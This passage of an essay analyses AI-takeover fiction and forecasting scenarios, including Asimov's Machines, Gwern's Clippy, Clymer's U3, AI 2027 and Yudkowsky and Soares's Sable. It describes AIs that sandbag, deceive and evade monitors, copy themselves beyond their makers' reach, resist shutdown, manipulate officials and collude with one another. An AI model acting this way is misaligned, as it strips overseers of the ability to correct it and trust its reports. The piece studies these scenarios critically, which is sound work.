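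Hiram Mackenzie, in Ottawa, is the only one of the four with technical training. He explains that nobody could have fed the Machines false data, because a Machine checks each figure against all its other data. If someone told it that the average July temperature in Iowa was 57 degrees Fahrenheit, it would not give an answer. Only a large set of false figures that all agreed with one another could fool it, and no human could construct one. Mackenzie also insists that the Machine is only a tool. Cotton buyers still judge a bale by pulling out a tuft and feeling it, and because none of them can say what they are feeling for, they can't give the Machine the data it would need to do the same.

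All four co-ordinators are confident, each for a different reason. Asimov has them give useful evidence but judge it poorly. Ching has almost nothing to do, Szegeczowska no longer wants anything, and Ngoma can't find his files.

### The wrong conspiracy

Byerley reasons that if the Machines don't err and nobody can feed them false data, people must be receiving correct answers and ignoring them. He blames the Society for Humanity. Five directors of World Steel are members, and so are Villafranca, Vrasayana and at least one of the men behind the mercury mines. They are powerful men who hate taking orders from the Machines, and he thinks they are undermining public faith in the Machines so that they can seize power in the confusion. He plans to outlaw the Society and make every executive and technician swear that they don't belong to it.

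Calvin remarks that the men Byerley suspects have all done badly. Byerley says this is natural, since anyone who disobeys the Machines gets poor results. Calvin answers that nobody can disobey them in any way that matters. When an executive ignores a Machine's advice, it learns how far he strays and in which direction, and adjusts its next answer to compensate. If a manager always makes a tenth less than he is told to, the Machine can get 900 tons by telling him to make 1,000.

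Calvin replies that the Machines are working correctly, even though there is too much steel. They work for humanity as a whole, so for them the First Law has become a rule against harming humanity. The greatest harm they can foresee is economic disruption, and its most likely cause is somebody destroying the Machines. They must therefore protect themselves first, for everyone's sake, and they do so by easing their opponents out of positions of influence. This is recognisably instrumental convergence, with self-preservation as a means to a benevolent end, and Asimov published it 58 years before Omohundro's paper.

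| What happened | The first explanation | Calvin's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Vrasayana's iodine plant fails | A rival had better equipment | The Machine moved him to a job where he could do no harm |
| The Mexican canal is late | Villafranca made a mistake | The Machine wanted him out of his post |
| Output falls at Almaden | The owners ignored the Machine | The Machine is removing those owners |
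| World Steel overproduces | The surplus is trivial | Its directors are losing their grip on the industry |

Ngoma had told the anecdote about Villafranca as an example of how people make excuses. Villafranca had said that the Machine's answer changed between the first time and the second. If Calvin is right, he was probably telling the truth, and the Machine gave him a bad answer and then a good one when his superiors checked. That would make him the only person in the story who had caught a Machine deliberately giving a bad answer.

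### Why Calvin does not object

Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because people were always at the mercy of the weather, the fortunes of war and economic forces they didn't understand. The Machines do understand those forces and can use them to prevent the wars that everyone used to call inevitable. Byerley calls this horrible, but Calvin says it may be wonderful.

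Her view of history is the weak part of this argument. Rain could have ruined Villafranca in any century, but not because he had attended a conference in New York. People who learn how droughts work can also build reservoirs, whereas people who work out what the Machines are doing can do nothing with the knowledge, since the Machines will take it into account.

Calvin would say that this hardly matters if the Machines want what is good for people. She relies on the First Law for that, but the version she has just described lets a Machine harm individuals slightly for the sake of the rest, and leaves the Machine to decide what is good for humanity. She accepts that this good might turn out to be a farming society with fewer people, or even a rigid caste system, and that the Machines would steer towards it without telling anyone. Williamson's inventor, three years earlier, had left a similar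 gap because he forgot to limit what his humanoids counted as harm, whereas Calvin sees the gap and accepts it.

She also admits that she is guessing. Her best evidence is that the Machine told Byerley the matter admitted of no explanation, rather than that no explanation existed. She takes this to mean that knowing the truth would make people unhappy, which the First Law forbids. Her reading is clever, but Silver's readings of the same sentence were no worse. Her one prediction is that any move against the Society will run into trouble at every turn, but the story ends before Byerley tries. He might have met with trouble even if she were wrong, since he was proposing to strip people of civil liberties.

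In "Evidence", the preceding story in *I, Robot*, a rival politician accuses Byerley of being a robot. Byerley seems to disprove it by punching a heckler in front of the cameras, since a robot can't hit a human being, but Calvin later points out to him that a robot could hit another robot. She believes Byerley was a robot, though he had his body destroyed so that nobody would ever find out. If she is right, a robot already held the highest human office in the world, and the only character horrified that people have lost control is himself a robot. Her theory about the Machines applies on a larger scale what she told him in "Evidence", that a robot would make the best possible ruler and would step down after a decent term to spare people the pain of learning what had governed them.

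### The curse of knowledge

Asimov's reversal rests on a few dull business troubles, yet it is hard to finish the story without feeling that the truth was there all along. Vera Tobin, a cognitive scientist at Case Western Reserve University, wrote *Elements of Surprise* (2018) about this feeling. She explains it mainly through the *curse of knowledge*, the difficulty of recalling what it was like not to know something once one knows it.

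People who know the answer to a puzzle underestimate how hard it will be for others, and people who know how an election turned out overestimate how likely that result was. Tobin (2018), in *The science of the plot twist*, argues that storytellers exploit this weakness, because once readers know the ending, the clues seem plainer than they were. Her example is the film *The Sixth Sense*, in which a man takes his wife to a restaurant and she grabs the bill before he can reach it. She seems angry with him, but the audience later learns that he is dead and that, as far as she knew, she was eating alone. Years later, viewers still enjoy saying that the twist is obvious if you pay attention.

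The same thing happens with Vrasayana. On first reading, he is a digression in a long speech about yeast. After Calvin speaks, the remark that the Machine failed to warn him looks like a clue, and few readers could accurately recall how little they first made of it.

Authors have to set this up. In *When Stories Surprise Us* (2018), Tobin explained to Levin how they do it, using William Faulkner's novel *As I Lay Dying*. A teenager called Jewel is tired all day and neglects his chores, and his family assumes he spends his nights with a woman. He is really out working to earn money for a horse. Faulkner has shown him longing for the horse, so readers have already seen the clue. The wrong theory comes from the family, so Faulkner can drop it without having lied. The truth also explains more than the wrong theory did. Asimov follows this method closely in "The Evitable Conflict", where every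 false reading belongs to one of the officials or to Byerley, and the narrator never endorses any.

Tobin also describes *anchoring*, the habit of starting from whatever idea comes first and making small adjustments to it. In one experiment she cites, legal experts argued for longer sentences after seeing higher numbers on a pair of dice. Byerley anchors the reader on the word "errors". When the Machines prove sound, he considers errors in the data, and when the data prove sound, he considers errors of obedience. Each step is sensible, but each keeps the assumption that something has gone wrong, which only Calvin rejects.

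The discovery can work even when the reader expects it. In the book, just before the story starts, Calvin tells the narrator that the Machines "are running the world", which would seem to reveal the ending. Tobin cites experiments by the psychologists Leavitt and Christenfeld in which spoilers often increased people's enjoyment, and suggests that someone who knows the ending sees more clearly how the early scenes lead to it. A forewarned reader still doesn't know how much of the world the Machines run. Although everyone in the story knows that they plan steel production, nobody suspects that they also plan people's careers.

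Asked in PopMatters' *Take It Apart by the Seams* what a critic should look for in a surprise, Tobin first suggested checking whether it is fair or only felt fair. "The Evitable Conflict" is less fair than its reputation suggests. Its twist depends on applying the First Law to humanity as a whole, a rule that first appears in the speech that uses it. Calvin also never explains the layoffs at Tientsin, one of Byerley's original four troubles. She doesn't mention them, and nobody connects them with the Society for Humanity. Ching's explanation about the yeast may be right. A reader who has just seen the other troubles explained is unlikely to notice that one is missing.

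Byerley's theory was about as satisfying a few pages earlier. It also explained scattered mishaps as parts of a hidden plan, and every name fitted. Calvin's theory is somewhat better, since it accounts for the Machine's silence and for why the supposed saboteurs gained so little, but it wins partly because she speaks last. The feeling that everything makes sense at the end of such a story is therefore a sign of good construction, and poor evidence that takeovers would happen that way.

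### Other ways of having lost

In "The Evitable Conflict", the machine controls an economy, two people suspect that it does, and neither can do anything about it. Later writers and film-makers changed each of these three elements.

| Work | What the machine controls | Who knows | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | The economy, and through it people's careers | Calvin and Byerley | Not if it anticipates their resistance |
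| Fredric Brown, "Answer" (1954) | Every large computer in the universe | Trillions of viewers | No, and a man dies trying |
| Arthur C. Clarke, "Dial F for Frankenstein" | The telephone network and what it connects | A few engineers | They think of it too late |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | Everything most people see and feel | A small resistance | Individuals can escape |
| *Terminator 3* (2003) | Military systems and computers everywhere | At first, two people in a shelter | No, but some people can survive it |
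| William Hertling, *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | A company's e-mail, then its resources | Its makers, after a while | Less easily as it gains resources |
| Neal Asher's Polity novels | Government and armed forces | Everyone | Few people want to |

### Lost at the flick of a switch

Brown's "Answer" is a couple of hundred words long. On live television, an engineer completes a circuit that will join all the great computers of 96 billion planets, and throws the switch. A colleague asks the first question, which no single machine has been able to answer, whether there is a God. The machine replies, "Yes, now there is a God." The engineer leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut.

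Brown keeps the false frame and the disclosure and leaves out nearly everything between them. Nothing goes wrong beforehand, so the reader only has to reinterpret the ceremony, with its gold solder and its speech, as a surrender. The machine wins only a moment before the disclosure, but people had made every decision that mattered before the story opened. The trillions watching were only an audience. Brown gives his machine no goal and no plan, and the lightning comes from a cloudless sky, so the story doesn't explain how a computer could seize power, but it does capture a way of building things that allows only one test.

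Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (collected in *The Wind from the Sun*, 1972) stretches the same moment over a day. Shortly after engineers link the national telephone networks by satellite, every telephone in the world rings at once. A group of telephone engineers discuss it, and one suggests that the network now has so many switches that it has become conscious, as a brain might, and that the ringing was the cry of a newborn. While they are enjoying the idea, reports come in of strange failures in other systems that depend on the network. By the time somebody suggests shutting down the satellites, it is too late.

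Clarke includes the anomalies that Brown leaves out, but they appear after the machine's victory, as symptoms of it. His characters are intelligent and well informed, and they reach the right answer in a single conversation, but they lose because they only discuss the problem. Unlike Asimov's Machines, which conceal what they are doing, Clarke's network hides nothing and has woken everybody up to announce itself.

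### A false world and a missing centre

*The Matrix*, directed by the Wachowskis, extends the false frame to all of experience. Neo, a programmer, thinks he lives in 1999, but he is lying in a pod about two centuries later, and machines that defeated humanity long ago are feeding him a simulation. One anomaly is a black cat that walks past a doorway twice in the same way. Neo takes it for déjà vu, but his companions recognise that the machines have just altered something in the simulation.

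A machine that controlled every perception could also suppress every clue, so the film needs people outside the simulation to tell Neo the truth. It reveals the deception early and spends most of its time on the contest that follows. Neo chooses to learn the truth. Cypher, another member of the resistance, dislikes the cold and the bad food of the real world, and he betrays his friends in return for a promise that the machines will put him back in the simulation. Asimov had asked whether people would be happier not knowing. Cypher thinks he would be, and the film makes him a traitor.

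In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines*, directed by Jonathan Mostow, the heroes wrongly believe they still have time. A computer virus is spreading, and the American military connects its new defence system, Skynet, to the wider network to remove it. The virus turns out to be Skynet. John Connor and Kate Brewster race to a mountain bunker to destroy the computer at Skynet's core, but find an old fallout shelter for officials. Skynet has no core because it is software running on ordinary computers all over the world. The robot protecting them knew they could not stop it. They were sent to the shelter to survive the war that is now starting.

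This trick is harsher than Byerley's because he only misread his evidence, while John and Kate spend the film's climax attacking a target that doesn't exist. In the earlier *Terminator*, Sarah Connor could win by crushing a single machine, and Mostow used the audience's memory of that kind of victory to make the false target believable. The film is a rare blockbuster that deals with the problem that a widely used system has no control room. It still kept the coming war and John's place in it, so the series could keep its promise of an eventual human victory.

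This is also one of the few stories of its kind that shows someone making a mistake. The general has doubts about connecting Skynet, but he goes ahead because the emergency is real and the tool is ready. Unlike "Answer", the scene shows that the pressure to hand over control may come from a problem the machine itself has caused.

### Office software and a comfortable defeat

*Avogadro Corp* uses this plot device in a workplace story. ELOPe, a program at an internet company, learns from a huge archive of messages and their results to suggest wording that will make an e-mail more likely to get the reply its sender wants. Its designer, David Ryan, fears that the company will cancel it and secretly gives it the goal of keeping the project going. ELOPe starts rewriting people's messages to get what it needs, and his team is delighted when extra servers and programmers arrive. The anomaly seems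 unusually natural because people don't question good news.

In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, Yu (2026) ranks stories by how well they anticipated real AI. Yu puts *Avogadro Corp* fifth and particularly praises its picture of software that works through systems a company already owns. The ranking is one reader's scoring of resemblance to real products, so it doesn't make the takeover any more likely. But it may help explain why the plot has aged well, since ELOPe doesn't need missiles and can act by sending requests that appear to come from the boss.

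The takeover is no secret in Asher's Polity novels, where AIs govern humanity under a superintelligence called Earth Central. People live for centuries and have all they need, there is little crime, and the AIs deal coldly with anyone who causes trouble. The takeover is known as the Quiet War, though Asher writes in *Brass Man* that even "war" is too dramatic a word for what was a "slow usurpation of human political and military power". People had long despised their human leaders, soon noticed that the AIs did the job better, and were too comfortable to revolt.

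Neal Asher's Polity novels leave little to reveal, since the losers know that they lost and are glad of it. The only twist left is in the name "Quiet War", which implies that a war took place and that almost nobody felt it as one. Whether it counts as a takeover depends on how much weight to give the losers' contentment. Comfortable people may sincerely prefer their rulers, but their preference isn't informative unless they could change their minds and act on it. In "The Evitable Conflict", the people who changed their minds lost their jobs, and everyone else kept reporting that they were satisfied. A satisfied majority under Earth Central would look the same whether or not the AIs would ever agree to leave.

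### Visible dependence, missing choices

The already-won twist is good at showing dependence, which is otherwise hard to see because it feels like convenience. Ngoma says that his people could manage without the Machine. Most readers accept this at first, as they would if a colleague said it about a phone. After the disclosure, they have reason to doubt him. He has never tried to manage without it, he forgives no mistakes except the Machine's, and when its answer conflicted with his engineer's, he believed the Machine without hesitation. Forster showed dependence by letting his Machine break down, whereas Asimov shows it while everything works, by making readers notice that they too had accepted the officials' word.

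The drawback of this device is that readers get little practice in deciding anything. Asimov Reviews calls "The Evitable Conflict" a weak story with no action in it, and complains of a general sense of ennui and helplessness. This is partly a matter of taste, but the device does make the characters helpless. Byerley investigates with energy and intelligence, and Calvin's explanation means that none of it could have made a difference. In *Elements of Surprise*, a review of Tobin's book, Marshall (2018) finds something similar in surprise plots generally, where the audience is always subject to the storyteller's direction and has little room to deal with the plot independently. In an already-won story, the characters are in the same position as the audience because the machine directs events as a storyteller does.

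A reader could learn from one decision in Asimov's world. People chose to use brains they couldn't check to design the next ones, and repeated this for ten steps. Somebody could have stopped at the third or the sixth. Asimov covers this history second-hand in a few lines, and the people who made the decision never appear. An author could reveal the machine's victory earlier, as the Wachowskis did, or let the reader see what the characters can't, as *AI 2027* does in its hidden phase. Either change weakens the surprise, because a reader who can see where the choice lies is no longer fooled.

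The device also teaches readers a doubtful habit of interpretation. Tobin told PopMatters that people are naturally inclined to impose tidy structures on the chaos of real life, and that stories may strengthen the habit. Every innocent explanation in these plots turns out to be naive, but real canals that run late nearly always do so for ordinary reasons. A person who had learned from Calvin to treat each delay as a message would be wrong far more often than Ngoma, and would be hard to correct, since a machine's silence and its denials would both fit the theory. As soon as Calvin has finished speaking, Asimov's characters drop the separate question of whether anyone could ever test a claim of hidden control.

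## Takeover scenarios written by people who work on AI

Some people who study or build AI have written takeover stories that show what the machine does at each step, and they invite readers to say which step is wrong. Asimov's readers, by contrast, have to take Calvin's word for what the Machines are doing.

Takeover scenarios written by people who work on AI usually give a date for each event, while novels can leave the takeover vaguely in the future. Readers also expect a scenario to explain which training method made the machine so intelligent and to cite the research, details a novelist can leave out. Some authors state probabilities, or at least say where they are less confident. Some write more than one ending to show which human decision they think matters most. Few scenarios do all of this.

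Several outlets regularly publish work that falls between ordinary fiction and scenarios. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, ends most issues of his newsletter *Import AI* with a very short story under the heading Tech Tales, followed by notes on what inspired it. Future Tense Fiction, a series that *Slate* began with the think tank New America and Arizona State University, pairs its stories with essays by experts on the subject. Both cover much more than takeover, and both put the facts in separate notes or essays that a reader can skip, whereas in a scenario the factual claims make up the plot.

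### Asleep while it escapes

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen has written for years about how AI models improve with size. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Gwern, 2022) depicts a *hard takeoff*, the kind of sudden leap that Bostrom had described, using only neural networks and training effects of kinds researchers already knew about. The story began as a reply in a forum discussion, and Gwern meant it to stretch readers' imaginations and make the AI of 2022 look strange again.

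A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts a training run one evening and goes out drinking. The run is too small to trigger an international reporting rule, so nobody reviews it. At three in the morning the model, HQU, suddenly improves, and the only sign is a small bump in a graph that no one is watching. HQU then reads an old web page about an imaginary AI, Clippy, that behaves well until it can seize power and make paperclips. HQU predicts text partly by working out who is writing, and it starts to consider whether it is Clippy. It puts the probability at 0.001%, but the reward Clippy could collect is so large that HQU begins to favour what Clippy would do. It treats each such choice as further evidence that it is Clippy. The probability climbs to 0.1%, and HQU copies itself to a badly secured computer outside the company.

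The researcher sleeps through this. By Sunday, copies are running on about a billion devices, and people have no hope of removing them all. Nobody traces the trouble to a rogue AI until Wednesday. In between, a government AI with elaborate safeguards raises the alarm, but the managers who read its message have no authority to shut anything down. They run the analysis again, and Clippy destroys the system while they wait. Meanwhile, the researcher's own model steals his cryptocurrency, and he argues with people online.

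Clippy doesn't know how the contest stands either, because it can't tell whether MoogleBook has noticed its escape. If nobody has, its safest plan is to hide for years, but if somebody has, delay would be fatal, so it hurries. Gwern calls this an understandable mistake. Clippy's haste gives people a few days of warning, which they waste.

The story comes in two versions. Readers first see plain text, and at the end they can switch to an annotated version with links to the research behind the details. The linked research shows that many of the story's ingredients already existed, but not that they would combine in this way. The plot depends on the AI's sudden improvement, for which Gwern lists possible causes, from a lucky design choice to a hardware fault, each beginning with "perhaps".

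### A company that watches the wrong screen

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) is about a slower machine and a company that does worry. Joshua Clymer is a technical AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, according to *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode that included an audio version of the story. He introduces the story as one of the futures that frighten him most, rather than the one he expects, and hopes that foresight will keep it fictional.

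The company's first models learn to operate computers. Their successor, U3, improves through repeated rounds of training on its own work, and soon it does most of the company's research. Its makers can no longer follow its reasoning. Some worry about this, but rival companies and countries are close behind, so they continue. U3 has developed its own aims but acts cooperative. Once it is superintelligent, it secretly takes control of the company's computer systems. It later helps cause a war and the collapse of civilisation, and the few survivors live in confinement.

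U3 wins when it gains control of those systems, because the company then sees only what U3 lets it see. In Asimov's story, people can't inspect the Machines because no human understands them. Clymer's engineers have instruments for inspecting U3, but the instruments run on computers that U3 controls. His version is easier to picture in a real office, and it suggests keeping the monitoring equipment out of the model's reach, a practical precaution that Asimov's doesn't suggest.

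### Making *AI 2027*

The longest and most detailed of these works is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, a champion forecaster; Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the others' material to make it readable. They say they aimed to predict accurately. They also wanted to start an argument, and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. In the notes, the AI Futures Project denies wanting to bring about the events by describing them.

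The authors wrote the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next and wrote that until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people role-play the decisions of governments, companies and AIs, and took comments from more than 100 people. Separate research papers contain the forecasts behind the plot, including when AI will write software better than any human and what goals it might have.

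In his 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like*, written more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted that models would work through problems in written steps and that the United States would restrict chip exports. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander jokes that Kokotajlo got everything right and then lists exceptions. The chip restrictions came in 2022, not in 2024 as Kokotajlo had predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't arrive. This is a good record for one forecaster over five years, but the 2021 scenario stopped well short of a takeover.

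The year in the title has caused a lot of confusion. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the authors began writing. By publication, all their medians were later than 2027, though they still thought 2027 the single most likely year. Both can be true because 2027 can be more likely than any other year but less likely than all later years combined. Alexander's subtitle was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". A few weeks afterwards, Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* under a headline that forecast total AI domination for 2027.

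### From office assistant to Agent-4

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AIs mainly to speed up AI research. The story expresses this speedup as a *progress multiplier*. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026, with a model called Agent-1. Agent-3 raises the figure to 4 in March 2027 and 10 by June, and Agent-4 reaches about 50 in September. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and its leading company, DeepCent, stays close behind OpenBrain after that.

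Agent-3 also stops thinking in words. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments can carry forward at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits of information with each fragment it writes. If it can instead feed its internal state, which consists of thousands of numbers, directly back into its reasoning, it can carry forward more than a thousand times as much information, but people can no longer read its thoughts. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that if the AIs that automate research still reason in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and its story should be more optimistic.

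In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 becomes disloyal without anyone intending it. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and rewards honesty only where someone can check it. It ends up wanting to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid a shutdown. Agent-3, which monitors it, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, as though it had been deliberately doing the work badly. Other tests suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover at odd moments. Each clue has an innocent explanation, and pausing Agent-4 could mean losing the lead to DeepCent, a rival that is only two months behind.

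An employee leaks the safety team's memo in October. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and executives, which must decide whether to stop using Agent-4. Readers then choose an ending.

### Governing after the end

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep going. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4, and tells the humans that the research is too complicated to explain. By November 2027, Agent-5 is working inside the company. The older models that monitor it are obsolete or colluding with it, and it has designed much of the monitoring system.

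In AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, powerful officials start talking to an AI called Agent-5 for hours a day in December 2027. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could still shut it down, so it gives good advice and waits. AI 2027 describes a holiday season with a booming economy, friendlier politics and wonderful new apps, then adds that this was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

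People live for about two and a half more years, and most of them think things are going well. Agent-5 still asks permission for important decisions, and officials nearly always give it. It convinces American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, while DeepCent's AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. In 2029 the two governments celebrate a peace treaty that the AIs proposed. It replaces both AIs with Consensus-1, a successor they designed together to serve themselves. Leaders and managers carry on, though most of their work is now a charade. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are in the way and kills nearly all of them with engineered diseases.

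AI 2027 uses the already-won twist but lets the reader in on the secret. Asimov's officials had small faults to explain, but Agent-5 knows what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure that none appears. The treacherous turn takes years, and people trust the machine more with each week that passes without trouble. Those who predicted disaster are mocked, and some of them say they were wrong.

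The authors think a superintelligence might be able to talk anyone into anything, but they expected readers to balk at that, so they limited Agent-5 to ordinary lobbying. They claim the story would work even if Agent-5 lobbied no better than a typical corporate lobbyist. That may be true of the scenes in Washington, where people already want to believe the system is safe. But Agent-5 also has to deceive every technical monitor for years, which no lobbyist could do.

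### The hopeful ending and its hidden losers

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain investigates. Outside experts isolate several earlier copies of Agent-4 and ask each one the same questions. The copies can't agree on a story, so they contradict one another, and their lies are enough to get Agent-4 shut down. The company then trains Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can see any plot it starts to form. It speeds up research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. The company uses it to work out a better training method, and by April 2028 has Safer-4, a superintelligence that turns out to be aligned, although the safety team admits at the time that it wouldn't be able to tell if Safer-4 were misaligned.

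This ending also contains a story in which the machine has already won, but the losers are China's leaders. Their model, DeepCent-2, passes its safety tests, but the tests run in datacentres whose security it may control. In July 2028 it secretly offers to betray its government to Safer-4. The two AIs draw up one treaty for the public and another for themselves. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells its own side only about the public treaty. China's leaders discover the truth around 2030, when their AI systems sabotage their attempt to put down protests.

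American voters don't know much more. Between ten and twenty executives and officials, including the President, control Safer-4 through the Oversight Committee, and when people at public meetings ask who is in charge of the AIs, the Vice President gives a vague answer. The AI Futures Project considers it equally plausible that the committee eventually gives up this power or keeps it. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the project's later work on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe the endings of *AI 2027* as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. That is harsher than the text requires, but a small group can still hold power over everyone else when humans keep control of the AI.

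### Objections and replies

Some critics of *AI 2027* were more pessimistic than its authors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) praises the work but calls the race ending its only realistic path, and says the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". The authors had largely conceded this. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible, and found the slowdown ending harder to write because they had to reach a good result from a bad starting point. They also warned readers not to treat the slowdown ending as advice.

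In July 2026 they published their own advice in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down AI development and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they recommend a "verified slowdown" and that Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be open about everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

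A more basic objection is that such a detailed story is almost certain to be wrong. Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specific events is useful even if those events are unlikely. Like Yudkowsky, the authors compare predicting their machines' plans to predicting a stronger chess player's moves. They invented specific plans anyway because they thought stopping at "it finds a way to win" would have lost much of the value. The tabletop exercises had forced them to be concrete, and they felt they understood the possibilities better afterwards.

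The most technical dispute concerned the dates. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete, in terms of how long they take a skilled person. *AI 2027* reports that this length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. One version of the forecast assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, all the doublings there can ever be take

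*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*.

If the first doubling takes four months, the AI can therefore handle tasks of any length within 40 months, however short its tasks were at the start. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal objected that this assumption drove the early dates and had little evidence behind it. The authors argued for such a curve on the grounds that an AI able to do everything a person can do has no limit on the length of its tasks, so progress on this measure must become very steep at some point. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the steep part begins. In July 2025 the AI Futures Project revised the forecast and made the median a year and a half later, and in December it corrected a graph that was supposed to illustrate the forecasting model but hadn't come from it.

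Other critics questioned OpenBrain's lead over its rivals. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), published on the project's own blog, retells the story with two strong American competitors, each only a month behind OpenBrain.

### Marking their own work

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with actual events. They estimated that progress on the quantities they could measure was about 65% as fast as predicted, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

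| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% by mid-year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A $500 billion valuation in June | OpenAI reached this by October |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead | 0–2 months between the top American companies |
| AI agents go on sale but struggle to get widespread use | Correct, in the authors' judgment |

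The authors reached 65% by averaging the results by category. A simple average of all fifteen numerical predictions gives 75%, because seven of them were about computing power, which mostly grew as expected. The result for time horizons varies even more, depending on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress in METR's figures was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the mistaken graph.

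The prediction that scored worst was how much AI would speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its starting estimate had been too high because it was made before METR published a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. In a discussion at the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that most of the poor score came from correcting that estimate rather than from slow progress since. He added that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario after the grading.

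The authors then used the 65% to adjust their dates. The scenario, published in April 2025, had its year of explosive progress starting 21 months later, in January 2027. At 65% of the speed, 21 months become about 32, which moves the start to the end of 2027 and the arrival of superintelligence to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, and allowing for that gave them mid-2028 to mid-2030.

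Their forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s. The early 2030s was Lifland's median, while Kokotajlo's was 2029. Later that month the AI Futures Project published a post to correct common misunderstandings about how its timelines had changed. In the spring, it reported that Kokotajlo had moved his date earlier again.

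Writers rarely publish a score for their own takeover stories, and this score shows that the early schedule wasn't absurd. But it tests the least controversial part of the story. The authors wrote that their forecast through 2026 was much better grounded than what followed, since it mostly extended existing trends. A company's revenue in 2025 is very weak evidence of whether an AI would conspire against its makers two years later.

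### Sable and the other stories

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, put a scenario in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) between the argument that AI is dangerous and their proposals for what to do. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and sets it to work on a large collection of mathematics problems. While working on them, Sable realises that its aims differ from Galvanic's and begins to plan. It copies itself onto outside computers, acquires money and human helpers, and later causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on AI. It then becomes a superintelligence, and everyone dies. People have probably lost once Sable is running outside Galvanic, and at that point nobody knows it has escaped.

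The video channel AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute film and published notes on what it had changed. In the book, Sable has abilities that the best models lacked, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of language, so the channel brought it closer to current systems. People also can't read the thoughts of Clymer's U3 or the later models of *AI 2027*, and the tools for reading neural networks largely fail on Gwern's HQU. All four hidden victories therefore depend on machines whose thoughts people can't follow. If developers kept the ability to follow them, these plots would be much harder to write.

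Yudkowsky and Soares answer questions about the story on the book's website. In *Resources for Part II* they say that it isn't a prediction, since a long series of choices that each seem plausible soon adds up to an unlikely path. They believe the destination is easier to predict than the route. They also explain some choices a novelist would recognise. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says Galvanic is fairly careful in order to give Sable a challenge. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* they say that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which would have let them skip the middle chapter. They thought this could really happen but that readers would find it less believable. They accordingly call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic" in *Why did you pick this setup?*

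This protects Yudkowsky and Soares from criticism of the details, but it also means the story can't do much to support their conclusion, because one path to extinction doesn't show that nearly all paths lead there. They accept that a hundred stories would be more convincing than one, and say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. They invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which things go well, and predict that the AI in it will be unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak.

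Their answer also sketches a few openings they didn't use. In one, AI gradually takes over more of the economy without any breakthrough. People patch each fault as it appears, and things are mostly fine. Then, on an ordinary Tuesday, the AIs become able to shut humanity out if they work together. No AI escapes that day, and people don't hold a vote they could later regret.

### Failure without a conspirator

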